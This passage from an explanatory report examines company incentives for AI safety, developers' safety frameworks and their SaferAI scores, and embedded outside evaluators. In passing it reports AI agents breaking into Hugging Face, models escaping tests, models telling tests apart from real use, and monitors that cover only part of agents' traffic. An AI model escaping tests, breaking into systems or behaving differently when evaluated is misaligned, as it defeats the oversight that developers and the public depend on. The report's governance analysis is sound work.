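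The dilemma depends on the payoff of 4 for racing alone. If racing alone is dangerous for the company that does it, the payoff might be 2. Each developer would then prefer to slow down if it could be sure the other was doing the same, and a reliable way to check on each other might be enough. With a payoff of 4, each developer would still be tempted to cheat, so the checks would need to be backed by penalties. The signatories' fear of catastrophe points to a payoff below 4, though the money at stake could push it higher. When Coxon resigned, both Anthropic and OpenAI were preparing to sell shares to the public, at valuations that could exceed a trillion dollars each.

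Events over the summer only partly support the claim that no company can slow down alone. After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, Altman said the incident had forced the company to pause its model training, and Nolan reports that Anthropic took similar steps while it investigated its own incidents. Evidently a developer can stop for a while without falling behind its competitors. But on 28 August OpenAI began training a model significantly more powerful than the best one it had released, so the pause doesn't show that a company could slow down for long.

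Competition explains less of the problem at ordinary companies. The Manchester researchers found the same lack of agency in university research teams, which compete to publish but not to sell a product. The clinics have no rival about to release a better booking assistant, yet their engineers could still fail to build the nurse rule.

### When safety work pays, and when it costs too much

Some safety work needs no special treatment because it earns or saves money. The shop loses money whenever its agent refunds the same coat twice, so it will fix that flaw anyway. In a study by Wang and colleagues, 13 of 16 participants mentioned customers as a reason to give responsible AI more priority. A participant from a hiring company said the company would get no customers unless it built trust among underserved communities and small firms. A company that can't afford to compete on the size of its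 models can try to compete on trustworthiness.

Executives at Anthropic and OpenAI make a broader version of this argument. Nolan reports that they see no inherent conflict between safety and capability, since more powerful models also seem to follow users' intentions better most of the time. The executives accept that the consequences can be worse when such a model goes wrong. Customers will pay for a model that reliably does what they ask, but have much less reason to pay for protection against a rare disaster that would mostly hurt other people.

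Organisations can also spend too much on safety. Suppose the vendor spends a week reviewing each of its 20 yearly releases, and an average release earns $50,000 a week. The reviews cost $1 million a year in delayed revenue. If they only remove the 1% chance of a $20 million leak, they prevent $200,000 of expected harm, and the vendor would do better to review only the four releases that touch payment details. Delay can also hurt the public. If the clinics' assistant spots urgent messages sooner than the receptionists do, every week of extra checks makes some patients wait longer.

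Critics of bureaucracy and critics of lax companies should both object to compliance theatre. A checklist that nobody uses to change the product takes up engineers' time and protects no one. It may also make them less patient, so that they resist a useful check later.

### Release gates and reserved time

The interview studies don't compare companies that adopted a remedy with similar ones that didn't. The evidence for each remedy is therefore limited to practitioners' accounts, a few episodes and arithmetic like the vendor's.

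The strongest case is for a release gate, a rule that certain work must be finished before launch. It needs no estimate of the harm. Ali and colleagues found that the priority given to launches obstructed safety work, but a gate makes the launch depend on the fix. Ahlawat and colleagues report that ethics staff relied on making their checks a normal part of the release process, but that these checks often failed to change the product. Teams can pass a gate that requires only a document without changing the product. The vendor's gate should instead require a result, for example that an outside tester has spent two days trying to extract payment details and failed.

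Robinson's resignation suggests that we shouldn't expect too much from safety checks before launch. OpenAI's launches already came with the safety reports he oversaw, and he blamed the culture rather than a missing rule. If the person who decides whether a launch has passed also has to meet the launch date, they will tend to approve it on time.

Reserving time for safety work helps when other work always takes priority over a safety fix. If the vendor reserves one day in ten of its engineer's time for safety, the two-week fix takes 20 weeks. That is slow, but without reserved time the work might never start. Within the reserved time, the fix competes only with other safety work, so the team can rank it by risk.

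OpenAI pledged 20% of its computing power to a team that was gone within a year, which shows how easily a reserve can disappear. A reserve is more secure if it is assigned to a task rather than a team, if somebody publishes how much of it the company used, and if only the board can cancel it.

### Pay, reporting lines and protection for staff

Pay is an obvious thing to change, since the Manchester participants said that leaders rewarded speed. A product manager whose bonus is 1% of new revenue would get $26,000 a year from the exchange feature and nothing from the fix. But a bonus that shrinks with each reported incident could do harm, because executives would gain when their staff report fewer. It would be safer to base bonuses on measures that executives can't improve by ignoring problems, such as the share of planted test incidents that staff find within a day, or the number of overdue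 safety fixes. There is less evidence for changing bonuses than for release gates, so a company should try it on a small part of the bonus first.

An independent reporting line lets safety staff take a concern to someone who isn't responsible for the launch, such as a board committee. This addresses the lack of authority that Ahlawat and colleagues describe. However, as the case for OpenAI's merger implies, a separate team may hear about a design too late to change it easily. The vendor could let its safety engineer work alongside the product team every day while the board alone decides that engineer's pay and dismissal. The engineer's ability to stop a release matters most, and a board can check it by asking when the engineer last stopped one.

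Several findings suggest that staff need protection when they speak up. Vlasceanu says her interviewees worked in places where raising concerns "costs you professionally". At the frontier developers, 267 of the July letter's 1,134 launch-day signatories, nearly a quarter, signed anonymously even though a chief executive had signed it, according to a copy of the list in *Pacing the Frontier* (akrolsmir, 2026). Some may value their privacy, but others probably feared for their jobs or career prospects.

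A promise not to punish anyone helps a company hear about a problem, but the problem still has to get onto the engineers' priority list. The vendor could require someone outside the team that built the product to answer every safety concern in writing within ten working days. Employees also have some power. Brookings observes that no single employee may be able to stop a model's release and that others will replace those who resign, but that the people who build AI could organise, as technology workers have done at Amazon and Google. The July letter was an example, though its signatories made their request to the government rather than to their employers.

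### Liability and procurement

Liability makes a company count harm that it would otherwise ignore. In the vendor's case, that multiplies the fix's score by ten, enough to move it above many small features but not above the exchange feature. Liability has less effect on a small company. A vendor with $2 million can't pay $20 million in damages, so it still bears only a tenth of the harm unless it has to carry insurance, in which case an insurer that expects to pay for a leak has a reason to insist on the fix.

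Fear of lawsuits can also discourage good safety practice. One of Wang and colleagues' interviewees said their company worked on responsible AI but was too scared of bad publicity to talk about it, or even to introduce anything visible. A company that feared the courts in the same way might avoid writing down a known flaw, so that no document could show it knew. Lawmakers can reduce this temptation by counting a recorded risk and a prompt fix in the company's favour.

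Procurement rules work more like a release gate, because a customer can refuse to buy until the fix is done. Suppose a chain of shops will sign a contract worth $3 million a year only if the vendor closes the flaw first. Each week of delay costs the vendor about $58,000 in lost sales, so the fix scores about 29,000 and ranks ahead of the exchange feature, without anyone having to estimate the chance of a leak. A small shop that spends $5,000 a year has no such influence, but a trade association or a public buyer could set the same condition on behalf of hundreds of customers. They would also need to ask for the test result, because the vendor may otherwise send only a policy document.

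## Is there evidence that risk management frameworks reduce harm?

The shops that buy the vendor's refund agent have good reason to ask for a test result as well as a policy document, because staff may not follow the policy, or its controls may not work even when they do. Someone who says that a framework "works" may have evidence for any of four different things.

| What the evidence shows | What the clinics might have | What could still be wrong |
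|---|---|---|
| A policy exists | A signed rule that a nurse reads every message mentioning chest pain | Nobody follows it |
| Staff carry out its steps | Records showing that a nurse read 98% of those messages within an hour | The nurse misjudges them |
| Its controls work | A trial in which the nurse spots 95 of 100 planted urgent messages | Many patients have heart attacks without mentioning chest pain |
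| Harm falls | Fewer patients get worse while they wait than before the rule | Something else changed, such as a mild winter |

Policies are the easiest of these to study, because companies publish them.

### What twelve developers promise in writing

At a summit in Seoul in 2024, AI companies agreed to publish frameworks for managing severe risks from their models. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) scored the twelve resulting frameworks against 65 criteria. The study comes from SaferAI, a French non-profit. Its criteria are based on a framework that several of the same researchers had proposed as a model, which draws on industries such as aviation and nuclear power.

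A framework scores 0% on a criterion if it doesn't mention the subject, 50% if it covers the subject moderately but with important gaps, and 100% if it meets the highest possible standard. A commitment worded as "we may" scores lower than one worded as "we will". Two researchers divided the first round of scoring between them, and two others reviewed every score for consistency. The overall score weights four areas equally.

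| Developer | Overall | Governance | Treating risks | Identifying risks | Analysing and evaluating |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 34% | 49% | 41% | 26% | 21% |
| OpenAI | 33% | 35% | 38% | 32% | 28% |
| G42 | 24% | 38% | 24% | 17% | 18% |
| Meta | 21% | 15% | 20% | 23% | 27% |
| Google DeepMind | 20% | 12% | 27% | 22% | 21% |
| Microsoft | 18% | 25% | 28% | 7% | 13% |
| Amazon | 18% | 21% | 23% | 11% | 16% |
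| xAI | 16% | 16% | 5% | 22% | 21% |
| NVIDIA | 16% | 23% | 14% | 14% | 11% |
| Magic | 11% | 10% | 8% | 12% | 14% |
| Naver | 10% | 18% | 8% | 7% | 7% |
| Cohere | 8% | 7% | 12% | 7% | 5% |
| Median | 18% | 20% | 21% | 16% | 17% |
| Best provisions combined | 54% | 75% | 54% | 47% | 39% |

The last row shows what a company would score if it copied the best provision any of the twelve had written for each criterion. (The paper's abstract gives 51%, apparently because it uses OpenAI's 28% for analysis instead of the combined figure of 39%.) A typical developer could triple its score by copying these provisions.

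The gap is widest in governance, where companies could borrow risk committees and internal audits from banks. In analysis, even the combined score is only 39%, which suggests that some of the methods don't exist yet. Ziosi and colleagues similarly distinguish practices that companies neglect from problems that nobody has solved.

Some of the lowest scores were for commitments to look for unknown risks. Nine of the twelve developers scored zero, and the other three scored 10%. Amazon and G42 earned their 10% by suggesting that adversarial testing might reveal new risks, and NVIDIA by saying it may test for "emerging risks". An earlier OpenAI framework had promised a dedicated workstream for finding unknown risks. Developers could easily narrow this gap by promising to run something like the shop's guide-word exercise before each release.

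The median score was 6% for mitigations against loss of control, in which a model acts against its developer's wishes and escapes correction. Developers mostly described research they intended to do. Better drafting would not help much, because these mitigations are still an open research problem.

No developer said what probability of severe harm it would consider unacceptable. OpenAI defines severe harm as death or grave injury to thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. xAI's threshold for misuse is more than 100 deaths or $1 billion in damage. Without a probability, an outsider can't tell whether a model that has not yet caused a disaster is within the limit.

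### What the scores leave out

The scores measure what developers say they will do, so a developer could write a framework that scored 100% and then ignore it, while a careful company that published little would score badly. Stelling and colleagues also checked only whether a provision was present, not whether it was any good. A capability threshold set too high to catch a dangerous model would score the same as a sensible one.

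For 16 of the 65 criteria, the best provision came from a company outside the five that led in model capabilities (Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, xAI and Meta). These outside companies may have better ideas, or they may promise more because they face less pressure to deliver. The paper discloses that SaferAI helped write G42's framework, which came third.

Google DeepMind objected to an earlier round of the ratings in July 2025, which also used 65 criteria. According to Semafor's *AI risk management practices are severely lacking* (2025), the company said the assessment didn't take all of its safety efforts into account. The later paper also deliberately excludes research and the reports that accompany new models, which affects the ranking. AI Lab Watch, a project that counts such work, gave Google DeepMind 20% and Meta 5%, whereas SaferAI's paper puts Meta one point ahead.

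Still, SaferAI excluded reports on individual models because a framework is supposed to set out what a company will do in future, and those reports describe what it did for one model.

### Promises that change

A written commitment offers less protection if the company can rewrite it when it becomes inconvenient. Two developers revised their frameworks during SaferAI's assessment, and both revisions lowered some of their scores. xAI dropped a commitment to have outsiders test its safeguards and replaced "would" with "may" throughout. Google DeepMind replaced its example of dangerous acceleration, a doubling of the pace of AI research, with "substantially accelerating from historical rates". Neither company clearly explained its changes, so outsiders can't tell whether the companies had learned something or just made their commitments easier to keep.

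Anthropic did explain a larger change, which was to remove its commitment to pause unilaterally from version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, released on 24 February 2026. According to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, the original policy committed the company to pause if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of capability. The 34% in the table is for version 2.2, so it doesn't reflect the change.

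SaferAI updated its own ratings in July 2026. In the same month, the non-profit Future of Life Institute published its *AI Safety Index* (2026), which used SaferAI's indicators for safety frameworks but a different panel of experts. The panel gave Anthropic's framework a B−, OpenAI's a C+, Google DeepMind's a C, Meta's a C− and xAI's a D. These grades can't show whether frameworks improved after SaferAI's paper, because different people awarded them on a different scale.

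The panel did conclude that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped earlier commitments to pause if their systems approached danger thresholds, as Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) also reports. Some now make a pause depend on what competitors do. A company may have good reasons for that, but the original commitments were meant for situations in which stopping would be expensive.

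### Whether developers do what they promised

There is some evidence that frameworks change what developers do. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a scientific review guided by more than 100 experts, reports that in 2025 several developers applied stronger safeguards as a precaution when they could not rule out that new models had crossed capability thresholds. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* says that the company switched on one such set of safeguards in May 2025, that doing so "did prove feasible", and that other developers adopted broadly similar frameworks within months of the company's first policy.

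This is the best evidence for the frameworks so far, because the companies spent money on safeguards that their policies called for. But it comes mainly from the companies themselves, and some might have taken the same precautions without a written policy.

Other commitments were not kept as well. xAI released its Grok 4 model in July 2025 without a model card, although it had committed to share evaluation results. In cybersecurity tests, Grok 4 also exceeded specific capability thresholds in the company's draft framework. The final framework, published in August, no longer contained those thresholds.

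People can disagree about whether a company has kept even a simple promise. Fortune's *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of breach of trust* (2025) reports that Google published a six-page model card for Gemini 2.5 Pro three weeks after it made a "preview" of the model publicly available. The lawmakers called this a "failure to honour" the commitment Google had made at the summit, while Google DeepMind stood by its approach. Anyone drafting a commitment to publish "at release" would have to specify whether a preview counts.

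Bengio and colleagues conclude that the effectiveness of these frameworks is uncertain. Few outsiders have checked compliance, partly because most frameworks are recent, companies publish little, and there is no standard audit. An earlier study of voluntary commitments found that companies had kept some much better than others. Bengio and colleagues also think it is too early to assess in detail how new laws, such as California's SB 53, affect companies' practices or the risks themselves.

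### Recommended controls and tested controls

In *Mapping AI Risk Mitigations*, Saeri, Lloyd George and colleagues (2025) extracted 831 mitigations from 13 documents and sorted nearly all of them into 23 types, such as staged deployment, whistleblower protection and incident reporting. The list is useful to companies looking for controls to adopt because it shows what experts and governments recommend, but the researchers did not set out to measure whether those controls work.

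A mitigation can be recommended often without being proven to work. In the list of 831 mitigations drawn from 13 documents, NIST's generative AI profile supplied 203 and a UK government document supplied 170, so two documents account for 45% of the list. If either had split its advice into fewer items, some types of mitigation would look less popular. Four of the 13 documents also don't link their measures to particular risks, so readers have to guess what each measure is meant to reduce.

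The documents also overlap with the scorecards. One is the Future of Life Institute's 2024 index, and another is the model framework behind SaferAI's criteria. Because the recommendations and the scores come partly from the same people, a developer that adopts the recommended measures will tend to score well even if the measures do nothing to reduce harm.

Researchers have better evidence for some technical controls because they can attack a model's safeguards and count how often the attacks succeed. Bengio and colleagues report that the success rate has been falling but remains relatively high. They also find limited evidence on how well safeguards work across the many ways people use AI. Models increasingly distinguish tests from real use, so a good test result may not hold in practice.

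Management practices are harder to test through repeated trials. A researcher can run a jailbreak 1,000 times in an afternoon, but can't repeatedly introduce a risk committee at the same company to measure how many launches it stops.

### Why nobody can yet say that harm has fallen

None of these studies compares harm before and after companies adopted a framework, or between adopters and similar companies that did not adopt one. They therefore can't show whether frameworks reduce harm.

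A simple comparison of incidents would be misleading. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, the four developers that publicly disclosed in 2026 that their models had escaped from tests, are among the five highest scorers in SaferAI's table. This may be because they build more capable models, run more tests and search their records more carefully than a company like Cohere. That explanation is more likely than frameworks causing break-ins.

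Better monitoring causes the same problem within one company. Suppose a developer has 50 incidents in a year and finds 60% of them. It then adopts a framework, and the next year it has 40 incidents and finds 95%. Its reported incidents rise from 30 to 38, although actual incidents fell by a fifth. The developer could estimate how much its detection rate changed by planting test incidents each year and counting how many it finds.

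Ordinary companies can more easily test this directly because their harms are common enough to count. Suppose a chain of clinics wants to know whether adopting a framework halves the share of urgent messages that its AI assistant misfiles, from 2% to 1%. It could randomly choose half of its clinics to adopt the framework now and have the rest adopt it later. To have an 80% chance of detecting the improvement, it would need about 2,300 urgent messages in each half, and probably more because clinics differ. At 200 urgent messages a month across the chain, that would take 23 months. Ten chains of the same size could do it together in about ten weeks.

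New laws give researchers another chance to gather evidence. The EU's rules for high-risk systems start to apply in December 2027, and researchers could compare error rates before and after that date, or between companies the rules cover and those they don't. But somebody has to measure error rates before the rules apply, because the comparison will be much weaker if companies only start counting errors when the law requires it.

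This kind of test isn't possible for catastrophes that have never happened. For example, a framework can't reduce the number of deaths from AI-designed weapons, because that number is already zero. The best available evidence would be that controls withstand serious attacks and that near-misses become less frequent, with both measured the same way over several years.

### What aviation had that AI lacks

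Commercial aviation shows that a safety programme can set a numerical goal and check whether that goal was met. In 1997 a US government commission called for an 80% cut in the fatal accident rate within ten years. Airlines, manufacturers, unions and officials then formed the Commercial Aviation Safety Team, which studied past crashes, ranked their causes, chose fixes and tracked whether airlines had installed them.

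One major cause of deaths in air crashes was crews flying working aircraft into ground they couldn't see. The fixes included equipment that compares the aircraft's position with a terrain map and warns the pilots in time to climb. According to the Federal Aviation Administration, the risk of death on American commercial flights fell by 83% between 1998 and 2008.

The administration credits new aircraft, regulations and other activities as well as the team, so the 83% can't be attributed to the team alone. The link is still more convincing than a before-and-after comparison, because investigators knew why the crashes happened and the equipment directly addressed that cause.

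Aviation had several advantages:

- **A reliable count.** An airline can hardly hide a crash, and the authorities know how many flights took off. Many AI harms go unnoticed, and developers rarely publish how often people or agents use their models.
- **Independent investigators.** The National Transportation Safety Board investigates American crashes and doesn't work for the airline or the regulator. AI developers mostly investigate their own incidents, or invite an evaluator of their choice.
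- **Protection for people who report mistakes.** Since 1976 NASA has collected confidential reports from pilots and others, who can avoid some penalties for unintentional violations if they report promptly. A developer's employee who reports a near-miss has no equivalent.
- **Time to learn.** An aircraft type flies for decades, so a lesson from one crash can protect passengers on millions of later flights. A developer may replace a model within months.
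- **Compulsory fixes.** The regulator required terrain warning equipment on most airliners. A developer can rewrite its own framework.

AI companies can't do much about the pace of change without slowing down, but governments and companies could act on the other conditions now. Counting harms is the most urgent, because without a count nobody could tell whether independent investigations or compulsory fixes had helped. A programme that copied aviation too closely could still neglect slow psychological harm, because it is harder to count.

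### Evaluators inside the companies

Outside evaluators can help check whether a company follows its own policy, which is hard to learn from published documents. In *An update on independent evaluators*, published in October 2026, Anthropic announced that it had given six staff of METR, a non-profit evaluator, access similar to an employee's. Anthropic can't veto their reports, but it can require narrow redactions. Its other evaluators get less access and more limited rights to publish.

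OpenAI followed in mid-November with *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire, all of which test or study AI models. Each organisation works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask them to delay publication.

These terms improve on developers' earlier written commitments. In SaferAI's evaluation, all twelve developers scored zero on promising to let outside evaluators publish without interference. Anthropic's older policy promised a third-party review about once a year, but only of whether the company had followed its procedures, so a reviewer could confirm that a safety report was filed on time without checking whether it was right.

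An embedded evaluator can gather evidence on both whether a developer follows its framework and whether its controls work. Suppose the framework requires a monitor on every internal agent. Someone reading the framework would see only the requirement, but an evaluator with access to the logs could find that the monitor covers only half of the agents' traffic. The evaluator could then plant harmful runs in the covered half to see how many the monitor catches.

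The agreed scope limits what an evaluator can find. An evaluator whose agreement covers only monitoring might never see how executives decided to launch a model, so its report could be accurate and still miss the most serious problem. Delays in reporting matter most just before a launch, because a warning that appears a month later can't affect the decision. Redactions are sometimes necessary for security, but they should leave the conclusion intact and show readers where the company has removed something.

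Anthropic compares the METR staff to the examiners whom regulators station inside large banks. The comparison is more accurate about their access than their authority, because a bank examiner works for an agency that can order the bank to change its practices. METR can only publish its findings and hope that Anthropic, its customers or a government acts on them. The companies also chose these evaluators, and an organisation that wants to be invited back may soften its criticism, even if nobody asks it to.

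METR now works inside both companies, so it is well placed to start the kind of count that aviation had. It could ask each company to report control incidents and near-misses per million agent runs every quarter, using one definition, and publish the share of planted incidents that each had detected. Two companies would be too few to show that a framework caused any improvement. But after a year or two, readers could see whether incidents per run were falling or the companies were only describing them better.
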